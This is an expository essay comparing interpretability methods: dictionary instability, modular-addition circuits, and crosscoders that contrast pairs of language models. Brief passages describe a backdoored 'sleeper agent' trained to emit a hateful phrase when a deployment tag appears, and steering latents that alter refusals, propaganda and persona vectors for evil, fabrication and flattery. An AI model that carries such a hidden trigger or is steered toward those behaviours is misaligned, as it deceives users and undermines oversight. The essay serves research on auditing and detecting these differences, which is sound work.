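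The experiment also provides a baseline for comparisons between models. If two dictionaries for one model can differ in 70% of their latents, then separate dictionaries for two models could differ just as much even if the models were identical. Bricken and colleagues had already encountered this ambiguity when they trained separate dictionaries on two small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model. They wrote that the poor matches might reflect different features in the two models or just different ways of dividing up the same features.

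A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it learns one dictionary for both models. But that dictionary still comes from one training run, and a run with a different seed could produce different latents with different relative decoder norms.

### Splitting and composition

Dictionary size changes the units even when everything else is fixed. The best-known effect is what Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. Any of these dictionaries could reasonably describe how the model handles base64, depending on the question.

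Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, which makes results from different sizes harder to reconcile than if latents only split. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, uses an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes to explain why latents merge. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and shape, and needs two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are the axes of a plane, "blue square" is the diagonal between them. The sparsity penalty pushes the larger dictionary toward the nine combinations even though the network represents color and shape separately.

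Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary latents can be broken down further by training a second, much smaller dictionary on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into entries for scientists, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E, among others, so it doesn't seem to be indivisible. But the small dictionary explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein latent may contain something these entries don't capture.

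Small dictionaries, by contrast, leave information out. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some latents only duplicated what was already there, but others added new information. For example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. No size they tried gave units that were both complete and indivisible, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

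### Absorption and the level of sparsity

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a less visible effect, in which a specific latent absorbs part of a general one. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active there instead, and its decoder vector contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero sharply reduced the model's tendency to give the correct first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

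Sparsity is again the cause. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so a faithful dictionary would need two active latents for it, while a dictionary with absorption needs only one and reconstructs the activations just as well. This is the third dictionary from the plane. If the horizontal axis stands for "starts with S" and the vertical axis for "short", the vertical feature never occurs alone, so the sparsest pair of latents is the horizontal axis and the diagonal. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

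Absorption matters for comparisons because a latent can fail to activate on inputs that fit its label. Two models might both represent that "short" starts with S, and a crosscoder might have a shared latent labeled "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short". Someone who tests only that latent would wrongly conclude that neither model represents the first letter of this word. But absorption probably doesn't explain the results on seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with sparser dictionaries and longer training, while in their experiments both changes made the seeds agree more.

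The number of active latents also affects which units a dictionary learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with artificial vectors generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. A dictionary with an average of 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 5, its latents mixed features that tended to occur together, and with 18 it also learned some mixtures. The dictionary with 5 active latents had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary with the true features under the same limit (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most dictionaries in common use have too few active latents.

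This result doesn't entirely fit the pragmatic view. The artificial data had a correct decomposition, and training with the right setting recovered it. If the same is true of language models, some of the variation among dictionaries is error, and some dictionaries are better decompositions than others.

### What a count of shared latents depends on

A count of shared latents depends on the dictionary's size, sparsity, random seed and training text. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model shared 99% of latents, a figure that might be high for any dictionary, since fine-tuning usually changes little. But if a larger crosscoder splits one shared base64 latent into three, the number of shared latents rises by two even though the models are no more alike. The percentage also changes unless the latents exclusive to one model split at the same rate.

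The training text affects which features get latents. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) reports that dictionaries trained on web text did not give a sparse, interpretable decomposition of the direction that controls refusals in a small Qwen chat model. Training a new dictionary on chat data fixed this. A crosscoder trained on web text could miss a difference in refusals between two models for the same reason, which would inflate the share of common latents.

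Some features may not be single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that language models arrange concepts such as days of the week, ages and colors along curves and surfaces. A dictionary can cover a curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with dictionaries that cover one circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents. If two models both have the circle, a count of their shared latents could be 4, 8 or 24, although they share only one circle.

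Lindsey and colleagues warned that a crosscoder is also a further step away from the literal model. Adding the reconstruction error back in makes the simplified description predict exactly the same activations as the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the description has the same causes. They noted that when a crosscoder treats a feature in several layers as one unit, the causes it describes probably differ from those in the network. They still thought the gain in simplicity could well be worth it, and that seems right for many purposes, such as finding candidate differences between two models, which doesn't require a single correct dictionary.

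### What unstable dictionaries do not show

A model could still have a definite, stable set of features that current methods recover badly. Paulo and Belrose held the model fixed, so the disagreement they measured comes from the training of the dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older dictionary learning algorithms often recover a unique dictionary, in theory and in practice, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike.

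The remaining 30% match is far more than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. These recurring latents also seem to matter more than the others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that they carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. They also found that even the unstable latents span similar regions of activation space from seed to seed.

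A dictionary reflects the model as well as the text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. The richer latents in the original dictionary must therefore come partly from what the model had learned, even if another dictionary would have divided it up differently.

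## The view that models can share features and compute differently

Even if a dictionary recovered a model's true features, and a second model had exactly the same ones, the two models could still use them differently. It is hard to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody has a complete account of how a large one computes anything. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to analyze completely, especially those trained on modular addition.

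Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both kinds learned to place the numbers around circles, and both could reach perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds used different algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza.

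### Two ways to add on a circle

Let $p$ be the modulus, let $k$ be a whole number called the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$. Both algorithms start by mapping each number $t$ to the point $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, which lies on a circle at the angle $wt$. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face. With a higher frequency, the same numbers wind around the circle more than once.

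The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work, adds the two angles.

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the combined angle, using the identity $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by how closely its own point lines up with the result:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(a,b,c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

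The Pizza never multiplies the two inputs.

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle at the angle $w(a+b)/2$ or directly opposite, and its distance from the center is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$.
3. Double the midpoint's angle by taking absolute values, which works because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
4. Score each $c$ against the result:

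$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(a,b,c) = \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The doubling matters because two pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. Modulo 12, both 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 equal 8, but their midpoints are at 120 and 300 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 240 degrees, the position of 8. The midpoints for one answer therefore fill two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

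The two algorithms suit different parts of a transformer. Attention multiplies two quantities computed from the input, so it can supply the product that the Clock needs. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

### The pair 1 and 7

The two formulas differ by one factor, which depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. The following table shows its effect modulo 12 with $k = 1$, for four pairs that add up to 8. It gives the scores for the correct answer and for the nearest wrong answer, 9.

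| Pair | Clock, $c=8$ | Clock, $c=9$ | Pizza, $c=8$ | Pizza, $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. The factor is $|\cos(-90°)| = 0$, so the Pizza's score is 0 for every $c$. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, although their sums are different. A Clock and a Pizza with this one frequency represent the inputs identically, but only the Clock can determine that the answer is 8.

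Trained networks compensate for this weakness by adding up scores from several frequencies. With an odd modulus, no pair is exactly opposite on any circle, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. The three main circles in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the Pizza's factor is only 0.03 on the first circle, but it is 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, and the total still favors the correct answer.

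Zhong and colleagues exposed the difference by removing circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of $a - b$. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The Clock network still got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on $a - b$. Comparing only the complete networks' answers, or only their circular representations of the inputs, would have shown no difference.

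The pure Pizza formula can fail however many circles a network uses. Modulo 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle at every odd frequency. At every even frequency, the correct answer, 8, shares a position with 2, so the two tie. A network that relied on the formula alone could therefore never add 1 and 7.

### Whether trained networks are really Clocks or Pizzas

The formulas prove that features don't determine the computation, but they don't prove that trained networks fit either formula. Later work has made it less clear whether they do.

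Zhong and colleagues relied partly on two measurements to tell the Pizza from the Clock. The first compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two inputs. The Pizza uses only the inputs' average, so the sensitivities should match. Their similarity was 99% in the example of a Pizza and 33% in the example of a Clock. The second measures how little the correct answer's score depends on $a - b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock. They also trained networks with attention ranging from fully fixed to fully learned. As they allowed more learned attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of learned attention. They suspected that some networks near the boundary were hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

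Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the ReLU layer in the fixed-attention networks doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this doubling only by trying every input. Each neuron responds most to midpoints in one direction and passes its output on at twice that angle. The sum over the neurons approximates an integral that equals the required cosine, up to a constant. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation error was between 3% and 5%.

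They then compared the network's complete output with both formulas. The Clock formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza, although the network had no learned attention to multiply with. The explanation is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave adds a term to the score that is roughly proportional to

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

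For 1 and 7 modulo 12, the first factor is $-\cos(-180°) = 1$, so the extra term raises the score of 8 in exactly the case where the Pizza scores every answer equally. In general, it makes the total score depend less on $a - b$. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles of this kind but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. In the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, about 84% of the neurons had their second-strongest wave at twice the main frequency. A network can therefore follow the Pizza's steps and still produce almost the same output as the Clock, so a good fit to an output formula doesn't identify the algorithm.

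*On the geometry and topology of representations* challenges the distinction by examining networks that were supposed to be Clocks. In an ideal Clock, the combined representation of $a$ and $b$ lies on a circle because it depends only on their sum, whereas in a Pizza it fills a disc. The paper analyzed a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The paper also analyzed hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that both kinds implement the same algorithm and that the ideal Clock does not arise in practice.

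That is strong evidence that the first layer of a supposed Clock works mostly like a Pizza, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. The paper's statistical tests distinguish them on every measure it tried, even though the two measurements from *The Clock and the Pizza* overlap too much to classify every network. The paper also reports that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention respond to $a + b$ directly, as a Clock's would, and describes attention there as a weak non-linearity. The shared disc also doesn't explain why removing circles harmed one of the original networks so much less than the other. It seems most likely that learned attention produces a Pizza with some Clock mixed in.

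The same paper may contain a cleaner example of shared features with different processing. It describes networks without attention, trained in two versions, one that adds the representations of the two inputs and one that places them side by side. Both start from circles. The first produces the disc. The second keeps the two angles separate, so the combined representation is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the network's neurons respond about equally strongly whatever the value of $a - b$. The paper still counts this as support for universality, because all the networks carry out the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. But that map just adds two angles, so any network that starts from circles and gets the sums right must carry it out.

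### Which features recur

Networks can also share an algorithm without sharing features. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) compared networks trained to combine the members of seven mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, such as the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113, or the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The features it compared were irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining members, and an irreducible one can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency is an irreducible representation whose matrices are rotations.

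The evidence supported only the weak form of universality, in which models follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Every network they examined used irreducible representations, and they argued that every network multiplied the matrices, as the Clock does in the special case of addition. But the particular representations, their number and the order in which networks learned them varied between runs. The 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 varied in the same way. Most used three to five main frequencies, and across all the networks these frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. A circle of a particular frequency found in one network would therefore be missing from most of the others, even though most of them add in much the same way.

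A crosscoder might not reveal this difference. The simplest sparse dictionary for the input representations has one latent per number, active whenever that number appears. It would perfectly reconstruct the representations of any two of these networks with one active latent at a time, and every latent would be shared. The shared latents would show that both networks represent the numbers distinctly, but would show nothing about the circles the networks use to add them.

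On other tasks, the variation between runs is less random. Over Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned a one-dimensional representation called the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. They never learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than another with the same number of dimensions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, attribute the difference to circuit size. By their account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other. If they are right, which features recur depends partly on how many neurons a network needs to compute with them.

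### When researchers agree on the features but not on the circuit

Researchers have disagreed about which circuit these same networks use. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on five objects with the same architecture and found the same concentration on irreducible representations. But except in the simple case of the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. In their account, neurons detect cosets, which here are sets of reorderings with something in common, such as putting a given object in a given position. A typical neuron is active only when the combined reordering does not put that object there. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits either account.

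Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine. They proposed a more detailed circuit and tested whether a program could use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input, as a correct explanation should allow. Their circuit gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues note that this could partly reflect how they turned it into a program.

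All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams had described, but the proposed circuit fitted only 55. In the other 45, some of the necessary neurons were missing or the neurons didn't fit together as the circuit requires. This is arguably better evidence for the view than the Clock and the Pizza, because all the networks had the same architecture and task and differed only in their random starting points. But some of the 45 may only have worse versions of the same circuit, since one group of them had higher loss and larger weights.

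Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, but on a network where that account could not be true. The results again appeared to support it. Intervention results can therefore agree with a wrong explanation, so two language models may respond similarly to steering without sharing a mechanism.

### One abstract algorithm

The most ambitious reply is that all these networks share an algorithm at a higher level of abstraction. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) call this algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

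The exact theorem splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, 1 and 7 can be added modulo 12 by working modulo 4 and modulo 3 separately. Modulo 4, the inputs are 1 and 3 and the sum is 0, so the answer must be 0, 4 or 8. Modulo 3, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the sum is 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The answer is therefore 8, the only number on both lists.

This requires a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 has none. A wave can still divide the numbers roughly. At frequency 17 modulo 59, adding 7 moves a number only slightly around the circle, because 17 × 7 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore neighbors, and a neuron that is highly active for one is also active for the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and several frequencies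 together identify a single number. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number their networks learned grew in the same way.

The researchers tested the idea on transformers with fixed and with learned attention, and on networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. In many of the networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, though the later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a + b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use the frequencies that divide the numbers exactly.

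These results are good evidence that the networks have something in common beyond their answers. A network could have memorized a table of sums, for example, and these did not. But the template is permissive, because any wave satisfies the definition of an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. That is why the proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets is short. They compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections that remains the same method when programmers implement it with different data structures. On that comparison, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. That seems reasonable, but then knowing that two networks use the same algorithm no longer lets us predict what happens to the pair 1 and 7 when only one circle is left.

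It is also unclear how widely the template applies. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% met their strict test for circular representations. Representations in the others included lines and more complicated curves. Some of those curves could be several superimposed waves, which would fit the template, but Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

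### What "the same mechanism" can mean

McCracken and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the word "similar", which researchers often leave undefined when they make claims about universality. They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and how that algorithm is physically implemented. For modular addition, dividing the algorithm further is helpful.

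| Level of description | What two networks must share | Result for modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The answers | Shared by all networks with perfect accuracy |
| Strategy | Waves at several frequencies that jointly single out the answer | Shared by most networks studied, with unexplained exceptions |
| Operation | The way of combining $a$ and $b$ | Different for the ideal Clock and Pizza, a matter of degree in trained transformers, and different for disc and torus |
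| Particular features | The frequencies | Different from run to run |

A claim about strategy can reasonably extend to a network trained from a new seed, and probably to one with a different architecture. A claim about the operation needs to specify the architecture, and even then a trained network may mix two operations. A claim about a particular frequency holds only for the network it came from.

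Models can also agree at one level and differ at another. Two runs can follow the same strategy without sharing any frequencies, and an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza can use all the same frequencies but combine the inputs differently. A shared latent is evidence about particular features, so it can't establish whether two models share an operation.

The right level depends on what the claim is for. Knowing the strategy is enough to explain in general how such networks add. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing the operation. Building a monitor that reads a particular circle requires knowing the frequency, and such a monitor would fail on most new runs even though they add by the same strategy.

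## Whether joint training finds common features or imposes them

In arithmetic networks, researchers can check a shared feature against the arithmetic itself. In language models, they mostly have to rely on the dictionary, so its training objective matters. Training adjusts every latent of a crosscoder to lower one combined loss for both models. If sharing a latent between the models lowers that loss, some latents will be shared for that reason alone.

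The loss pushes latents toward being shared in some circumstances and toward being exclusive to one model in others. These two biases affect different latents, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel, and a raw count of shared latents can be too high or too low.

### Scarce latents favor sharing

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the bias toward sharing by comparing how much a latent reduces reconstruction error with how much it adds to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent for some concept lowers the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. The figures are made up, but the proportions follow from the loss.

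| Latents for the concept | Latents used | Error reduction | Penalty | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One exclusive latent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two exclusive latents, one per model | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The penalty and the error reduction both count twice for a shared latent, so its net benefit is 4, compared with 2 for a latent that serves one model. Two exclusive latents also have a combined benefit of 4, so sharing is better only because it uses one latent instead of two, which matters only if latents are scarce. When they are, a concept found in just one model is less likely to get a place in the dictionary, because a shared concept provides twice the benefit.

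An exclusive latent can compensate by being active more often, for example by covering several unrelated concepts. This fits the results of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who compared a base model, similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, with a fine-tuned version of it. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

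Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation by generating artificial activations for two models from a known list of features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than the 700 features it had to represent, so competition for latents seems to begin before they run out. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real dictionaries resemble the second case, because even their largest ones come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

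To relieve the competition, they also reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for common features, gave each reserved latent the same decoder vector in both models, and cut its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. The remaining exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. In one test, they compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior.

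This bias probably inflates the shared fraction mainly because features that only one model has are less likely to get a latent. It could also produce shared latents that represent different things in the two models, like the earlier rental-contract latent, which represented formal language in A and numbered clauses in B. Such a latent achieves nearly the whole error reduction of 6 and leaves another latent free to represent something else.

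### How a common feature can look exclusive

The loss can also hide what two models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues contrast the standard penalty's sum of decoder lengths with a single length for both vectors together:

$$\|\mathbf{d}^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}^B\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}^B\|^2}.$$

For vectors of length 5 and 0.5, the sum is 5.5 and the joint length is about 5.02. Shrinking the shorter vector to zero reduces the sum by 0.5 but the joint length by only about 0.02, so training with the joint length does very little to push that vector to zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint length doesn't produce exclusive latents. Whether a crosscoder has any exclusive latents can therefore depend on which formula its designers chose.

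Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the standard penalty creates false exclusives, the first of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model, and fix the latent's activation at 1. For a feature of strength $s$, training minimizes $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $d$ is the length of the decoder vector. The best length is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the decoder vector has length 1.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same feature at 15% of the strength.

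The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a common feature with a separate latent for each model. As the last row of the table shows, two exclusive latents have the same penalty and the same error reduction as one shared latent, so the standard loss does not favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a real crosscoder, with one latent exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

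Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, often for similar contexts such as chatbot behavior. Their artificial data reproduced this only after they gave both models the same features but let some of those features switch on independently in each. A crosscoder has only one activation per latent, so it represented each of these features as two exclusive latents. If this happens in real models, some "exclusive" latents represent common features that the models apply in slightly different situations.

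### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues measured how often false exclusives occur by training two crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One used the standard L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which instead keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. Both had about 100 active latents per token.

They used a method called latent scaling to check whether a latent that looked exclusive to the chat model really was. They calculated which multiple of the latent's contribution to the chat model's activations best fitted the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiple by the second. The ratio is near 0 if the latent really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They then repeated the calculation on two parts of the activations to find out why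 a latent had wrongly looked exclusive. The cause is shrinkage if the latent turns up in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct for the base model, and decoupling if it turns up in the part that other latents reconstructed.

Most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed this check, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues concluded that the L1 crosscoder's neat division of latents into base-only, chat-only and shared groups was an artifact of the loss.

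They also tested whether the exclusive latents mattered for behavior. They added the chat version of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents most specific to the chat model, the half with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of this gap over the first few words of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half and sometimes did worse.

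The result is good evidence that the relative decoder norm can identify real differences, given a suitable loss. It is weaker evidence about what the models share, because Minder and colleagues concentrated on latents exclusive to the chat model and left the shared ones relatively unexplored. Much of the difference between the models also lay outside both dictionaries, so the percentage of latents that are shared doesn't reflect it. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders couldn't reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they could.

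BatchTopK isn't neutral between sharing and exclusivity either. It limits how many latents can be active, so representing a common feature with two latents uses two places instead of one. That discourages decoupling, but a limit of this kind also favors sharing in general.

BatchTopK may also make dictionaries less stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied single-model dictionaries for networks in which one direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Without an L1 penalty, training can build this direction from many different sets of latents, and the set differs between runs. With an L1 penalty, 97% of the 50 most important latents in Gemma 2 2B recurred in another run, compared with 72.5% with BatchTopK. In GPT-2, the figures were 100% and 17.5%. If crosscoders behave the same way, the switch to BatchTopK that makes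 exclusive latents more trustworthy could make some of the most influential latents less so.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed the bias toward sharing more directly. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into one section for model A, one for model B and one for both. A latent in A's section can't read from B's activations or help reconstruct them, so training can't turn it into a shared latent.

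They first tried the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 5% of which belonged to only one of the two models. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a version with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. In all three designs, training recovered the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. This is the clearest evidence for the bias toward sharing, because the researchers knew which concepts were exclusive.

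The new design also generally produced more false positives. Some latents in the exclusive sections represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false alarm. For someone who wants to generalize from one model to its relatives, the more serious mistake is wrongly counting a latent as shared.

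They then compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B using a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and the other 90% available to both. They chose this split, so the 90% can't be evidence of how much the models have in common. Reconstruction quality doesn't help to choose a split, since the standard and the divided crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance.

To check the exclusive latents independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations. They used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, steered each model with its own version, and had a third language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rate how similar the effects were. Latents from the exclusive sections mostly received the top score for exclusivity. The latents most skewed toward one model in the standard crosscoder had more mixed scores, and many transferred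 almost perfectly.

Some latents in the exclusive sections correspond to real differences in behavior. One in Qwen's section controls how closely the model's answers follow the Chinese government's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it produced franker answers. The same direction, translated to Llama, had almost no effect. A similar latent appeared in all five runs of the divided crosscoder, which varied in random seed and the size of the exclusive sections. A latent for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's section in four of the five runs.

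A similar comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model unexpectedly found a latent that controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened this latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright concerns.

Most of the exclusive latents are harder to accept as truly exclusive. A random sample of those with the top exclusivity score includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama's section, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen's. Both models can surely write about all of these topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation and not a concept, so a top score may mean only that a linear map failed to carry the direction from one model to the other.

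Jiralerspong and Bricken also found near-duplicates in the two exclusive sections, including latents for hacking instructions, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. The two models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that some of these latents are false positives, and that the models may also implement the same safety behavior through different mechanisms. The design itself may also cause the duplication. Training will use the reserved latents for anything that lowers the error, so if there are too few real differences to fill both sections, common features will fill the rest. The divided crosscoder can apparently make shared features look exclusive to one model, the opposite of the false sharing that the standard crosscoder can impose.

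### Moving a steering vector from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken's best evidence that the shared section reflects something real comes from directions they found without any dictionary. They used an existing method to extract three "persona vectors" from Llama, which respectively make the model act evil, invent facts and flatter the user. No latent pointed in exactly the same direction as any of these vectors, and the closest latent to each had a cosine similarity of 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38.

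They translated each vector in three steps.

1. Find the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors are most similar to the persona vector.
2. Average the Qwen decoder vectors of the same ten latents, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
3. Rescale the average to the length of the original vector, and add it to Qwen's activations.

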